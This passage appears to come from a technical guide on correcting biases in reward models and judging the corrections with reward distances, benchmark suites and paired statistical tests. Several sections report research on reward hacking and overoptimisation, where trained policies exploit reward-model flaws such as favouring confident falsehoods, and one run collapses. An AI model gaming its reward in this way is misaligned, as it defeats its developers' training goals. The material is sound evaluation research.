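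The table applies some changes to the earlier three-response example, in which the reference policy produces A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The distances weight the three responses equally, and β is 1.

| Change to the reward | Scores of A, B, C | Rankings changed | EPIC distance | Optimal policy: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3 | – | 0 | 28%, 38%, 34% |
| Add 5 to every score | 6, 7, 8 | None | 0 | 28%, 38%, 34% |
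| Double every score | 2, 4, 6 | None | 0 | 7%, 27%, 66% |
| Raise C by 1 | 1, 2, 4 | None | 0.09 | 18%, 24%, 59% |
| Swap A and B | 2, 1, 3 | A and B | 0.50 | 61%, 11%, 28% |

Doubling the scores nearly doubles C's share of the output, but the EPIC distance stays at zero. EPIC is designed to ignore scale because an agent that only maximises reward behaves the same when every reward doubles, whereas a policy trained with a KL penalty behaves differently.

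EPIC also depends on the responses used to compute it. Suppose one response in a thousand is overconfident, and a correction raises the scores of those responses by three standard deviations without changing the others. The EPIC distance is about 0.05. But if the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.5, the correction multiplies the odds of an overconfident response by exp(6), or about 400. If the old optimal policy produced such responses 0.1% of the time, the new one produces them 29% of the time.

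Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward, measured by one reward function, an agent can lose by optimising the other. For single responses, the limit is 16 × K × (size of the scores) × distance, where K is the largest factor by which either optimal policy overproduces a response relative to the test set. If an optimal policy always writes a response that appears once in a thousand in the test set, K is 1,000. At a distance of about 0.05, the limit is then about 800 times the typical size of a score, which is too large to be useful in practice. If the response is missing from the test set, no K exists and the guarantee doesn't apply.

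*STARC* (2023) proves that EPIC doesn't limit the loss relative to the total reward an agent could have gained, which is usually what matters. It also shows that the distance can be above zero for two rewards that rank all policies identically. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes a variant called DARD, which uses a model of the environment to favour physically possible transitions. Any response is physically possible for a language model, but a developer can apply the same idea by computing the distance on responses the current policy actually produces.

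A correction is supposed to change the scores, so even a perfect measure of the distance between the old and new reward models could not distinguish repair from damage. The distance is more useful when measured separately for each type of comparison. A length correction should produce a clear distance on comparisons of long and short answers and almost none on refusals. If the distance on refusals is large, the developer knows to read those responses. A good result still doesn't guarantee that the correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed audit set, including any reward distance, can separate a successful correction from bias substitution or overcorrection. In their proof, changing only the reference policy changes the outcome, even though the reward models and the audit set stay the same.

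### Corrections that refit the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected their four reward models by refitting them on new comparisons. To make each one, they took an existing comparison in which neither response had the unwanted feature, used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response, and kept the label. Refitting on 1,500 of these comparisons, 500 each for length, jargon and vagueness, reduced the length skew from 60.1% to 45.2%, about halfway to the human rate of 33.7%. The average score on RewardBench fell by about 0.9%.

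The miscalibration rate for length fell by only 3.6 points, although the skew fell by 14.9. If every changed verdict had moved towards the human majority, the two would have fallen equally. Assuming both figures cover the same pairs, the reward models must have switched to the shorter answer against the majority's preference in at least 5% of all pairs, or about one in six of those where the majority preferred the longer answer. The judges were seldom unanimous, so some of these switches may not be real errors, but slice 2 of the length plan is meant to catch this kind of loss.

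Separate corrections for list structure and flattery raised miscalibration slightly, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, though both changes are within the margin of error. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute them to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did. Overcorrection is likely because the added feature always appears in the losing response in the training data, even when it is a list, which people like.

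They checked for side effects using the RewardBench average, which they acknowledge is a coarse measure. The results for the joint correction cover only the three features it targeted, so they don't show whether it changed the preference for flattery or lists. All the queries were single-turn and in English, and they tested only the reward model.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also refits on rewritten comparisons, but it uses a language model to look for the biases. This model reads two responses that a reward model has scored and proposes behaviours that might explain the difference. A second model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. Even after He and colleagues had trained the proposing model on these results, 38% to 48% of its proposals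 passed, so a plausible explanation of a score needs testing before anyone bases a correction on it.

Researchers examined 50 response pairs scored by one reward model and identified six suspect behaviours, including padding, polished wording and repeating the user's context. They then refit three reward models on comparisons in which the rejected response displayed one of these behaviours. Unusually, they also refit each model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data, to separate the effect of the correction from the effect of extra training. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks, and on its flattery category.

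| Reward model | Overall: before | Ordinary data | Targeted data | Flattery: before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% | 68.6% | 66.2% | 72.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| Skywork 1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% | 79.5% | 76.2% | 77.1% |

Ordinary data produced more than half of the overall gain in every case. A developer without this control would have credited the whole gain to the correction. Ordinary data also lowered the flattery score of all three reward models, so refitting can cause a regression even when the new data have no target. The targeted data more than offset this drop in two models, but Skywork still ended 2.4 points below where it started. Judging by the percentages, there were about 210 flattery items, so that loss is only five items and could be chance.

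He and colleagues checked general ability with JudgeBench, where one reward model gained 1.7 points and the other two lost 1.3 and 0.4. One of the six suspect behaviours is adding precise statements of uncertainty to seem credible. Penalising it could lead a reward model to score honest hedging lower, and none of the reported categories tests for this separately. A developer using this correction would need slice 7, which compares a hedged correct answer with a confident wrong one. The reported gains are in the reward models' rankings, not in the behaviour of policies trained on them.

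### Corrections that edit the reward model

A developer can also edit the reward model's internal calculation instead of changing its training data. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and its last layer combines these into a score. Fein and colleagues average the hidden states of padded correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct answers, and treat the difference as the direction that represents length. They remove each hidden state's component along that direction before the last layer computes the score. This linear edit requires little labelled data and no refitting of the reward model.

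The correction worked for length, for expressions of uncertainty and, in three of the five reward models, for the position of an answer in a list. It failed for flattery. On questions that the reward models could answer correctly alone, they still preferred answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without also weakening agreement with users who were right, because both kinds of agreement lie along the same direction. They also class a tendency to favour the style of particular language models as resistant to correction.

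The strength of the edit matters as much as its direction. In one test, Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the reward model's preferred statement tracked its accuracy on the question. Higher correlations are better:

| Reward model | Before | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
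| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Applying the correction at full strength doubled the correlation in the first reward model but cut it by more than half in the other two, where the preference for confidence had contained useful information. A developer who copied the best setting from the first model to either of the others would have worsened the property they were trying to improve.

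To check for side effects, Fein and colleagues measured average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit. They had set the largest acceptable loss at five points, roughly the spread among the top five reward models on the public ranking. That limit may be reasonable for showing that a method is not destructive, but it is looser than the 2- and 3-point limits in the length plan. The edits also generally narrowed the score gap between preferred and rejected responses. They interpret this as a sign that the debiasing worked, but it also changes the scale of the scores, so a developer would need to adjust β before retraining. They did not train policies, though a later best-of-N test by Lamparth and colleagues found that the length edit helped with four of the five reward models.

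In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) change only the weights of the last layer. For each of seven features, including length, formatting and confidence, they estimate a direction and reduce the score's dependence on it. They choose the edit strength that changes scores the most while lowering accuracy on 13,172 held-out comparisons by no more than two points. Combining several edits raised average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three tests of bias.

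These gains are hard to interpret because of how the tests were designed. The 18-point gain came from 1,000 comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer to one at least 1.3 times as long and with at least as much formatting. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. The 8.3-point gain came from a test containing only pairs in which the plainer response is better. An overcorrected model would therefore appear to improve on both tests, as happened when Shinoda and colleagues applied a length correction that gained on plain answers and lost heavily on formatted ones.

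The two-point budget is the main protection against this, but it applies only to the overall average. If comparisons in which the longer answer is better make up a tenth of the held-out data, accuracy on them could fall by 20 points without exceeding the budget. The search also favours the largest permitted change, so it will tend to use the whole budget. A developer could use the same method with a separate budget for each slice.

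BiasReducer also chooses its edits separately for each test, and for each of the seven parts of the third test, using the responses but not the labels. The reported gains therefore come from several edited versions of each reward model. A developer who plans to train one policy has to choose a single version and run every test on it.

Liu and colleagues reported accuracy by subject for the test of plain answers. Accuracy fell in two of the 20 combinations of reward model and subject, both times by less than a point. They also trained two small policies against one edited reward model and asked Claude Sonnet 5 to judge the quality, verbosity and flattery of the responses. Verbosity and flattery fell compared with training on the unedited reward, and quality held up. The judgments did not cover refusals or expressed confidence.

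### When there is no separate reward model

With DPO, a developer can inspect only the new preference data before training, because there is no corrected objective to score. The most useful check is to count how often a response with a certain feature wins when the other response lacks it. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the structured response won 65.5% of the time and the response with jargon won 54.4%.

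These counts can reveal an obvious mistake, such as a correction that makes the shorter answer win every time, but they don't predict how strongly a model will learn the pattern. Jargon had a win rate of only 54% in the Skywork data, but reward models trained on that data preferred the jargon version in 47.5% of matched pairs, more than twice the human rate of 20.9%.

The developer can run the matched pairs on DPO's implicit reward only after the training run that the test was supposed to make unnecessary. The results can resemble those from an ordinary reward model. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that an explicit reward model favoured the biased answer in 76.9% of pairs and DPO's implicit reward did so in 74.4%.

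That run may not take much compute. As a rule of thumb, training on a response takes about three times as much compute as scoring it. If scoring takes one unit, refitting a reward model takes about three units per response. DPO on a policy of the same size takes about four, because it also scores each response with the reference policy. Five attempts at a correction would take about 15 units per response with a reward model and 20 with DPO. But the developer with the reward model still has to train the policy by reinforcement learning, which involves generating new responses throughout, so the total may well be higher than with DPO. Each DPO attempt also produces a policy whose behaviour the developer can test immediately.

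A separate reward model most clearly saves compute when the correction is an edit, because the developer can try dozens of versions without training anything. It also makes faults easier to trace. If the retrained policy starts giving overconfident answers, the developer can check whether the reward model scores such answers too highly or whether the fault arose during optimisation. DPO computes its implicit reward from the policy itself, so this check isn't possible.

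A developer who uses DPO can still catch some faults before retraining by fitting a temporary reward model to the corrected comparisons and testing that model. These tests would catch faults in the data, such as labels that penalize every long answer, but would miss faults in a modified DPO loss, such as an excessive length penalty, because the temporary reward model never uses that loss. A short DPO run on a smaller model would include the modified loss, although a small model may not learn the same biases as a large one.

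## Reward-model benchmark suites and what their scores predict

A developer who has corrected a reward model can also run it on a public benchmark suite, a fixed collection of prompts and responses with known right answers. This takes little time; Malik et al. report that RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Bharadwaj et al. and Fein et al. both used a suite's average score to check their corrections for side effects. How useful that check is depends on what the suite contains and how well its score predicts the behavior of the trained policy.

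### What the main suites contain

RewardBench, released in 2024, set the format for later suites. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and the score is the share of items on which the reward model scores the better response higher. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a section of difficult chat prompts, where the better response is less flattering or refuses outright, and sections on safety and reasoning. The suite is now mostly of historical interest. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that scores are close to saturation and that the suite favours reward models trained on preferences from GPT-4. One reward model in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) scores 95.0. A large drop on RewardBench still points to damage, but a reward model that scores this high has almost no room to show an improvement.

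Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 as a harder successor to RewardBench, and leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Roughly 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unused questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model scores four responses, only one of them correct, so random guessing scores 25%.

| Domain | Prompts | The right response | What a fall suggests |
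|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contains no factual error | The reward model misses more errors, including small ones deep in the text |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | Explicit instructions count for less |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the correct answer | Correctness counts for less |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that the model should decline | The preference for refusing has weakened |
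| Focus | 495 | Answers the question that the user asked | Fluent but off-topic answers score too well |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | Correct answers no longer stand clear of wrong ones, or the reward model has favourites among them |

When a benchmark tests whether a reward model can pick the one right response out of four, a small loss in pairwise accuracy causes a larger loss in the score. If the model ranks the right response above any given wrong one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will rank it above all three 0.9³ = 73% of the time. If pairwise accuracy slips two points to 88%, the score drops nearly five points to 68%.

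The Ties domain needs a different rule because a question such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. Part of the score depends on whether every right answer scores above every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between the lowest right answer and the highest wrong one is larger than the spread between the highest and lowest right answers. If three colors score 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6, and the best wrong answer scores 1.0, the gap is 1.0 and the spread is 0.6, so the reward model passes both tests. If a correction then raises the third color to 4.0, every right answer still outscores every wrong one, but the spread grows to 2.0 and the reward model fails the second test. A policy trained on these scores would name that color almost every time.

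The Safety domain is meant to test both correct compliance and correct refusal, but each item compares one response that declines with three that comply. A length correction that made the reward model favour every refusal would therefore score well on it. Slice 5 of the length plan has the same problem when used without slice 6.

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors when style favours the wrong response. It takes its prompts from the same pool as RewardBench, and *RightDiff* reports 129 prompts in chat, 529 in maths, 228 in code and 441 in safety. The right and wrong responses each come in three styles, from concise to long and heavily formatted. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), matching each right response with each wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt, and the usual score is their average. In three pairs the two responses share a style, in three the right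 one is more elaborate, and in three it is plainer.

A developer should check accuracy on each of these groups separately. A drop on the pairs with matching styles suggests that the reward model has become worse at judging content. If accuracy drops only where the right response is plainer, the style bias has grown. If it drops only where the right response is more elaborate, the correction has probably gone too far. The average over all nine pairs can stay level while accuracy on one group drops, as it did in Shinoda and colleagues' test of a length correction.

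Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from LMArena, has two parts whose scores a developer should also keep separate. One contains 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 people who used a public chatbot site. The other has 2,555 prompts from established tests of knowledge, maths, code and instruction following, each with 32 sampled responses that software has marked right or wrong. A rule that always picks the longer response does better than chance on the human comparisons (see slice 2), but it averages 46% on the correctness part and 31% on code. A good length correction may therefore slightly lower agreement with the human votes while the correctness score stays level or rises. A drop in both scores is harder to attribute to a good correction.

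### When the average hides a loss

RewardBench 2's overall score is the plain average of its six domains. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same preference data from different starting checkpoints of Tulu 3 8B, an openly documented language model. Two of the best compare like this:

| Domain | Started from the imitation-trained checkpoint | Started from the DPO-trained checkpoint | Change |
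|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 73.3 | 75.2 | +1.9 |
| Precise instruction following | 38.8 | 38.8 | 0 |
| Maths | 57.9 | 62.8 | +4.9 |
| Safety | 89.8 | 86.0 | −3.8 |
| Focus | 88.9 | 85.5 | −3.4 |
| Ties | 60.6 | 64.0 | +3.4 |
| **Average** | **68.2** | **68.7** | **+0.5** |

Neither reward model is a correction of the other, but a developer who replaced the first with the second would see a slightly higher average score. Failures on Safety, however, would rise from about 46 to 63 out of 450, an increase of more than a third.

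The average also weights each domain equally, regardless of size. Ten extra errors in precise instruction following, which has 160 prompts, lower the overall score by one point, while the same number in Focus lowers it by a third of a point.

### Newer and narrower suites

The general suites are still in regular use. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, both parts of PPE and two others among its benchmarks. Much of the newer work covers what these suites leave out. In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) introduced a suite of 1,500 requests that a language model should answer by calling a software tool. The wrong calls are often nearly right, such as one that sets the number of players to 5 when the user said 6. Most of the specialised reward models they chose for their high RewardBench scores did not do as well on tool calls.

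This suite is relevant even to a length correction. In 123 of the 1,500 items, the wrong call leaves out a parameter, so the right one will usually be longer. A reward model that penalizes length too strongly could score the incomplete call higher, and no domain of RewardBench 2 tests for that.

*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow different stylistic preferences, controlling for correctness and varying only style. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly in 69.97% of pairs and picked the best response from a larger set in 49.27% of cases. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) covers legal questions, and *PRMB* (2026) covers long counselling conversations. *RubricBench* (2026) argues that the older general suites rely too heavily on outdated or trivial instructions, and supplies harder pairs with human-written criteria.

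A suite is worth adding only if it covers behaviour that the product depends on and the developer's own slices don't cover. Public suites may be contaminated, as already described, so a private slice on the same subject is better where one exists.

### Where the score predicts well

Malik and colleagues tested what RewardBench 2 scores predict in two experiments, with very different results. In the first, an imitation-trained Tulu model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests, including maths, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest, and the researchers graded the selections. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its selections was 0.87. Factuality was the most predictive domain.

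The close match is unsurprising because choosing the best of 16 responses is nearly the same task as choosing the best of four. Both depend only on how the reward model ranks the responses, and neither changes the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

The figure of 0.87 was measured on responses from a weaker language model. The researchers also tried using stronger models to generate the 16 responses, but found them unsuitable because so many of the responses were right that the reward model's choice made little difference. A developer with a strong policy may therefore find that best-of-N results on such tests barely vary with the reward model's score.

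LMArena's experiment used a different training method, DPO, and a better measure of success, blind votes by visitors to its chatbot site. The researchers had Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each chose which responses to prefer and which to reject, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each set of choices. Visitors then cast 12,190 votes comparing the policies. The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172 on the site's rating scale, which means people would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original model, which scored 1178, although these differences are within the margin of error.

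Of the measures that LMArena calculated from its human comparisons, plain accuracy predicted these ratings best. How well a reward model ranked whole language models against each other had almost no predictive value. The correlation reached 0.80 when the researchers scored each reward model by its weaker categories, which is a reason to test slices separately. LMArena suggests that the policy exploits any category where the reward model is weak. With only nine reward models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.96, and the researchers had tried many combinations of measures and categories.

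In this experiment, too, the reward models only ranked responses. The policy's training did not use the sizes of their scores, which may partly explain why accuracy did so well.

### Where the score stops predicting

In the second experiment, Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Every run started from the same imitation-trained Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 across nine tasks. The researchers kept the best checkpoint from each run.

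| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on data matching the PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but scoring poorly | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on other data | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

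The nine reward models in the first row differed by up to 19 points on the benchmark but produced almost equally good policies. The lowest-scoring of them produced a slightly better policy than the highest-scoring. The benchmark did identify the three very bad reward models, some of which the researchers had trained on reversed labels. The three reward models with the highest scores overall barely improved the policy.

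For the 14 reward models that remain after excluding the three bad ones, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.7 between benchmark score and policy quality after PPO. Under best-of-16, the correlation for the same 14 is about +0.65. A best-of-N trial would have favoured the reward models that did worst in PPO. RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE were no better at predicting the PPO results.

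The models in the bottom row came from a related family. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and a tokenizer but differ in their training after the first stage. Malik and colleagues did not establish why this difference matters so much, but they found that reward models tend to rank text from their own lineage slightly higher than other reward models do. A reward model built on Llama Instruct might therefore push a Tulu policy towards Llama-like responses instead of better ones, or it might score Tulu's responses less accurately. Matching the training data did not remove the problem, since all three models in the row were trained on the same preference data as some of the successful reward models.

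If a developer refits a length-corrected reward model from a newer, stronger checkpoint, the benchmark score will probably rise, but the retrained policy may still be worse. Malik and colleagues advise applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model. A developer should at least keep the base checkpoint and the mix of prompts fixed during a correction, so that any change in the score comes from the correction.

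The plateau in the first row is harder to interpret because an average over nine tasks could hide differences in length, tone or hedging between the nine policies. A correction is most likely to disturb these features.

### Equal accuracy, different policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the same question in a setting where they could measure the truth exactly. They trained ten reward models, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated one as the true measure of quality and the other nine as flawed copies, and repeated this with each of the ten, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they computed how much of the available improvement a policy achieved when it trained on the flawed copy:

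share achieved = (true reward after training on the copy − true reward at the start) / (true reward after training on the truth − true reward at the start)

If optimizing the true measure raises the true reward from 1.0 to 3.0, and optimizing the copy raises it from 1.0 to 2.0, the copy achieves half the gain, so its share is 0.5. The correlation between a copy's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Reward models with nearly the same accuracy still produced quite different policies. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, so they exploited the reward model's flaws more than an ordinary run would.

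The mechanism starts with selection. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Training favours responses with high scores, and a high score is partly good quality and partly lucky noise. Wen and colleagues give equations for accuracy and for the share of each gain in score that is real. The two reduce to a single formula:

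real share = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

At 90% accuracy, about 90% of any gain in score is real. That share falls to 50% at 75% accuracy and 21% at 65% accuracy. A correction that lowers accuracy from 75% to 73% would cut the real share from 50% to about 44%.

Accuracy alone is not enough to predict the policy. Under this formula, the true reward keeps rising for as long as the score does, only more slowly, but Wen and colleagues found exceptions. When one reward model stood in for the truth, the true reward hardly ever fell as optimisation continued. When they used another, the true reward rose and then declined under nearly all the flawed copies, though these were about as accurate as the copies in the first case. This decline, called overoptimisation, requires systematic errors, such as consistently scoring confident answers too highly, because the policy can learn to produce such answers.

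Which comparisons a reward model gets wrong matters as well as how many. Two reward models may each get a tenth of comparisons wrong, but training on one that confuses mediocre responses with slightly worse ones will do little harm, while training on one that gives its highest scores to confident falsehoods will teach the policy to produce them. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy best predicted downstream performance for PPO when the test compared very good responses with middling ones, and for best-of-N when it compared middling responses with poor ones. PPO moves the policy further, so it depends more on how well the reward model ranks the best responses.

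In a typical best-of-N trial, the selected outputs stay close to the original policy. Their KL divergence from it is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.8 for 16 samples and 3.2 for 64. To reach a divergence of 10, a developer would need about 60,000 samples per prompt. A trial that finds no problems therefore doesn't show what happens at divergences larger than those it tested.

Wen and colleagues also tested ways to make accuracy more predictive. Using more responses per prompt helped when the total number of responses stayed the same, although under PPO the advantage mostly disappeared once they counted the cost of labelling. For PPO, accuracy was less predictive when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. Sampling the test responses from the policy brought no consistent benefit, which is slightly surprising given how much the match between policy and reward model mattered for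 Malik and colleagues. But Wen and colleagues started every reward model from the same checkpoint as the policy, so the two never differed in lineage.

Even near-perfect accuracy does not guarantee low regret, which is the reward lost by optimising the wrong function. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about low training error. In the earlier example, overconfident responses rose from one in a thousand before the correction to 29% of the optimal policy's output after it. Only about 0.2% of randomly chosen pairs would include such a response, so a reward model that ranked all other pairs correctly would still be at least 99.8% accurate.

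### Accurate but hard to learn from

A reward model can also rank responses correctly and still train a policy badly, because its scores are too close together. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a particular policy's responses to a prompt. In the simplest kind of policy, each training step pushes a response up or down by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If two responses are equally likely and score 1 and 0, the pushes are +0.25 and −0.25. If they score 0.55 and 0.45, the ranking is the same but the pushes are a tenth as large.

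"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance in the rewards given to a policy's outputs for the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Cutting that variance to an eighth therefore doubles the lower bound on training time. A policy trained for a fixed number of steps may then improve less, even if the reward model is accurate.

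Razin and colleagues tested how a reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores affect training. They used one reward model as the true measure of quality and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several others. One of these ranked responses exactly as the true measure did, but its scores were compressed to a variance of 0.11. Training against it raised the true reward much more slowly than training against less accurate reward models. Of those, the one with the most widely spread scores had a variance of 0.63 and ranked only 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation with improvement in true reward was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 for a combination of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificially compressed reward model, and Razin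 and colleagues caution that accuracy is not always a bad sign. In longer runs, the less accurate reward models stop raising the true reward sooner and may start to lower it.

The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When Razin and colleagues paired four public reward models with several language models, no single reward model was best for all of them, which one ranking on a public leaderboard can't reflect.

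A correction can easily reduce the variance of a reward model's scores without changing any ranking, and rescaling the scores may not restore the variance. Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale, and the variances still differed almost sixfold. If the large gaps between scores involve only responses that the policy rarely writes, the scores of typical responses will stay close together after rescaling. Accuracy and best-of-N ignore the sizes of the gaps, so neither will reveal the problem. The developer has to measure the variance on the current policy's responses, which requires no labels.

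### Later evidence on what predicts a good policy

Reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response have become common since these studies. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models that scored almost the same on RewardBench 2 (88.5% and 87.9%, scored in pairs) and on two other tests. They then used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward kept rising in both runs, but one policy improved steadily and the other collapsed.

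The researchers looked for the cause in the reasons the reward models wrote for their choices. When someone is upset about a failed presentation, a reward model might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply but cite the reply's bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on that preference could learn to write bullet points. On RewardBench 2, the reward model behind the collapse gave an unsound reason for 36.7% of its correct choices, compared with 20.1% for the other model. Lai and colleagues report that ordinary accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policies, depending on the test. A stricter score, which counts a choice only if the reason is also sound, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

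That contrast depends heavily on the one collapsed run. Across the other six policies, the published averages give a correlation with policy quality of about 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. With only six policies, this difference could be due to chance. Another limitation is that one language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them. Checking the reasons still looks worthwhile for this type of reward model, because a collapse is the outcome a developer most needs to foresee and ordinary accuracy did not predict it.

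Refitting a reward model can raise its accuracy while making its reasons less sound. Lai and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model to choose correctly without regard to its reasons. Its accuracy on one human-labelled test rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct choices with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. The policy trained on it did not perform worse in this case, averaging 59.4 compared with 59.1 before.

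Specialised suites have not solved the prediction problem either. Ma and colleagues compared six reward models' scores on their personalisation benchmark with the quality of policies trained on them. The rank correlation was 0.37 for PPO and 0.26 for best-of-N. Their benchmark did better than the earlier personalised ones they tried, but neither correlation is statistically significant, since with six reward models that takes about 0.89. *PRMB* reports a best-of-N rank correlation of 0.70 on counselling conversations, against 0.63 for RewardBench 2, a difference too small to favour either. *UXBench Pro* (2026) cites another suite, RMB, for the finding that pairwise accuracy correlates only weakly with the quality of the trained model.

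### What a change in the score justifies believing

These results support different conclusions depending on which way the score moves, provided that the base checkpoint and prompts have stayed the same.

If a domain's score falls by more than chance would explain, the reward model may now rank that kind of response less accurately, or the old labels may have shared the bias that the correction removed. Reading the items whose results changed should show which. A fall of a few points is a reason to test that behaviour closely after retraining, but it doesn't establish that the policy will get worse, since much larger differences disappeared in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs. A fall to a score close to random guessing, or below it, is enough reason to stop before retraining.

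A higher benchmark score is good reason to believe that the reward model ranks the suite's responses better. The developer should check that the correction didn't just give the model a bias that raises the score, such as a growing preference for refusals on the Safety domain. Even a real improvement is a much more reliable predictor of better best-of-N picks than of a better policy after reinforcement learning. The developer should never treat an improvement in one domain as offsetting a fall in another.

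A developer can conclude very little from an unchanged average without checking each domain. If every domain is also unchanged, the correction probably caused no large loss of ranking accuracy on the kinds of response in the suite. However, the reward model's scores for different responses could still have moved closer together, or it could now give its highest scores to a kind of response the suite lacks, so no benchmark score on a fixed set can guarantee that a correction worked. The developer should compare reward variance before and after the correction, and then retrain.

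## Telling a real loss from noise

Suppose the developer scores 2,000 held-out comparisons with both the old reward model and the corrected one. The old model ranks 1,600 of them correctly, or 80.0%. The corrected model gets 90 of those wrong but correctly ranks 60 that the old model got wrong, so its accuracy is 78.5%.

Scoring the same text again gives practically the same number, so the corrected model certainly did worse on these 2,000 comparisons. We can't be as sure that it does worse on comparisons outside the set, because another draw of 2,000 might have included fewer of the kind that the correction broke. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of the US standards agency's statistical guide, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. Error bars for generalized accuracy are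 wider because they include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. A developer usually needs generalized accuracy, since users won't send the test prompts.

### Pairing the scores

Each accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.89 points for the old model and 0.92 for the new one. If the two accuracies were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(0.89² + 0.92²) = 1.28 points. The loss of 1.5 points would then be only 1.2 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 24% of the time, so the loss would look like noise.

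But the two accuracies aren't independent, because both models scored the same comparisons:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 1,510 | 90 |
| **Old model wrong** | 60 | 340 |

The models agree on 1,850 comparisons, mostly because some are easy for both and others are hard for both. Those comparisons add nothing to the difference between the scores, yet the independent calculation counts them as a source of uncertainty. McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the 150 on which the models disagree. If the correction made accuracy neither better nor worse in general, each of these would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The test statistic is

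(losses − gains)² / (losses + gains) = (90 − 60)² / 150 = 6.0

Under a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, this gives a p-value of 0.014, so a split at least this uneven would be rare if nothing had changed. The paired standard error is 0.61 points, less than half the unpaired one. Matching it without pairing would take about 8,800 comparisons.

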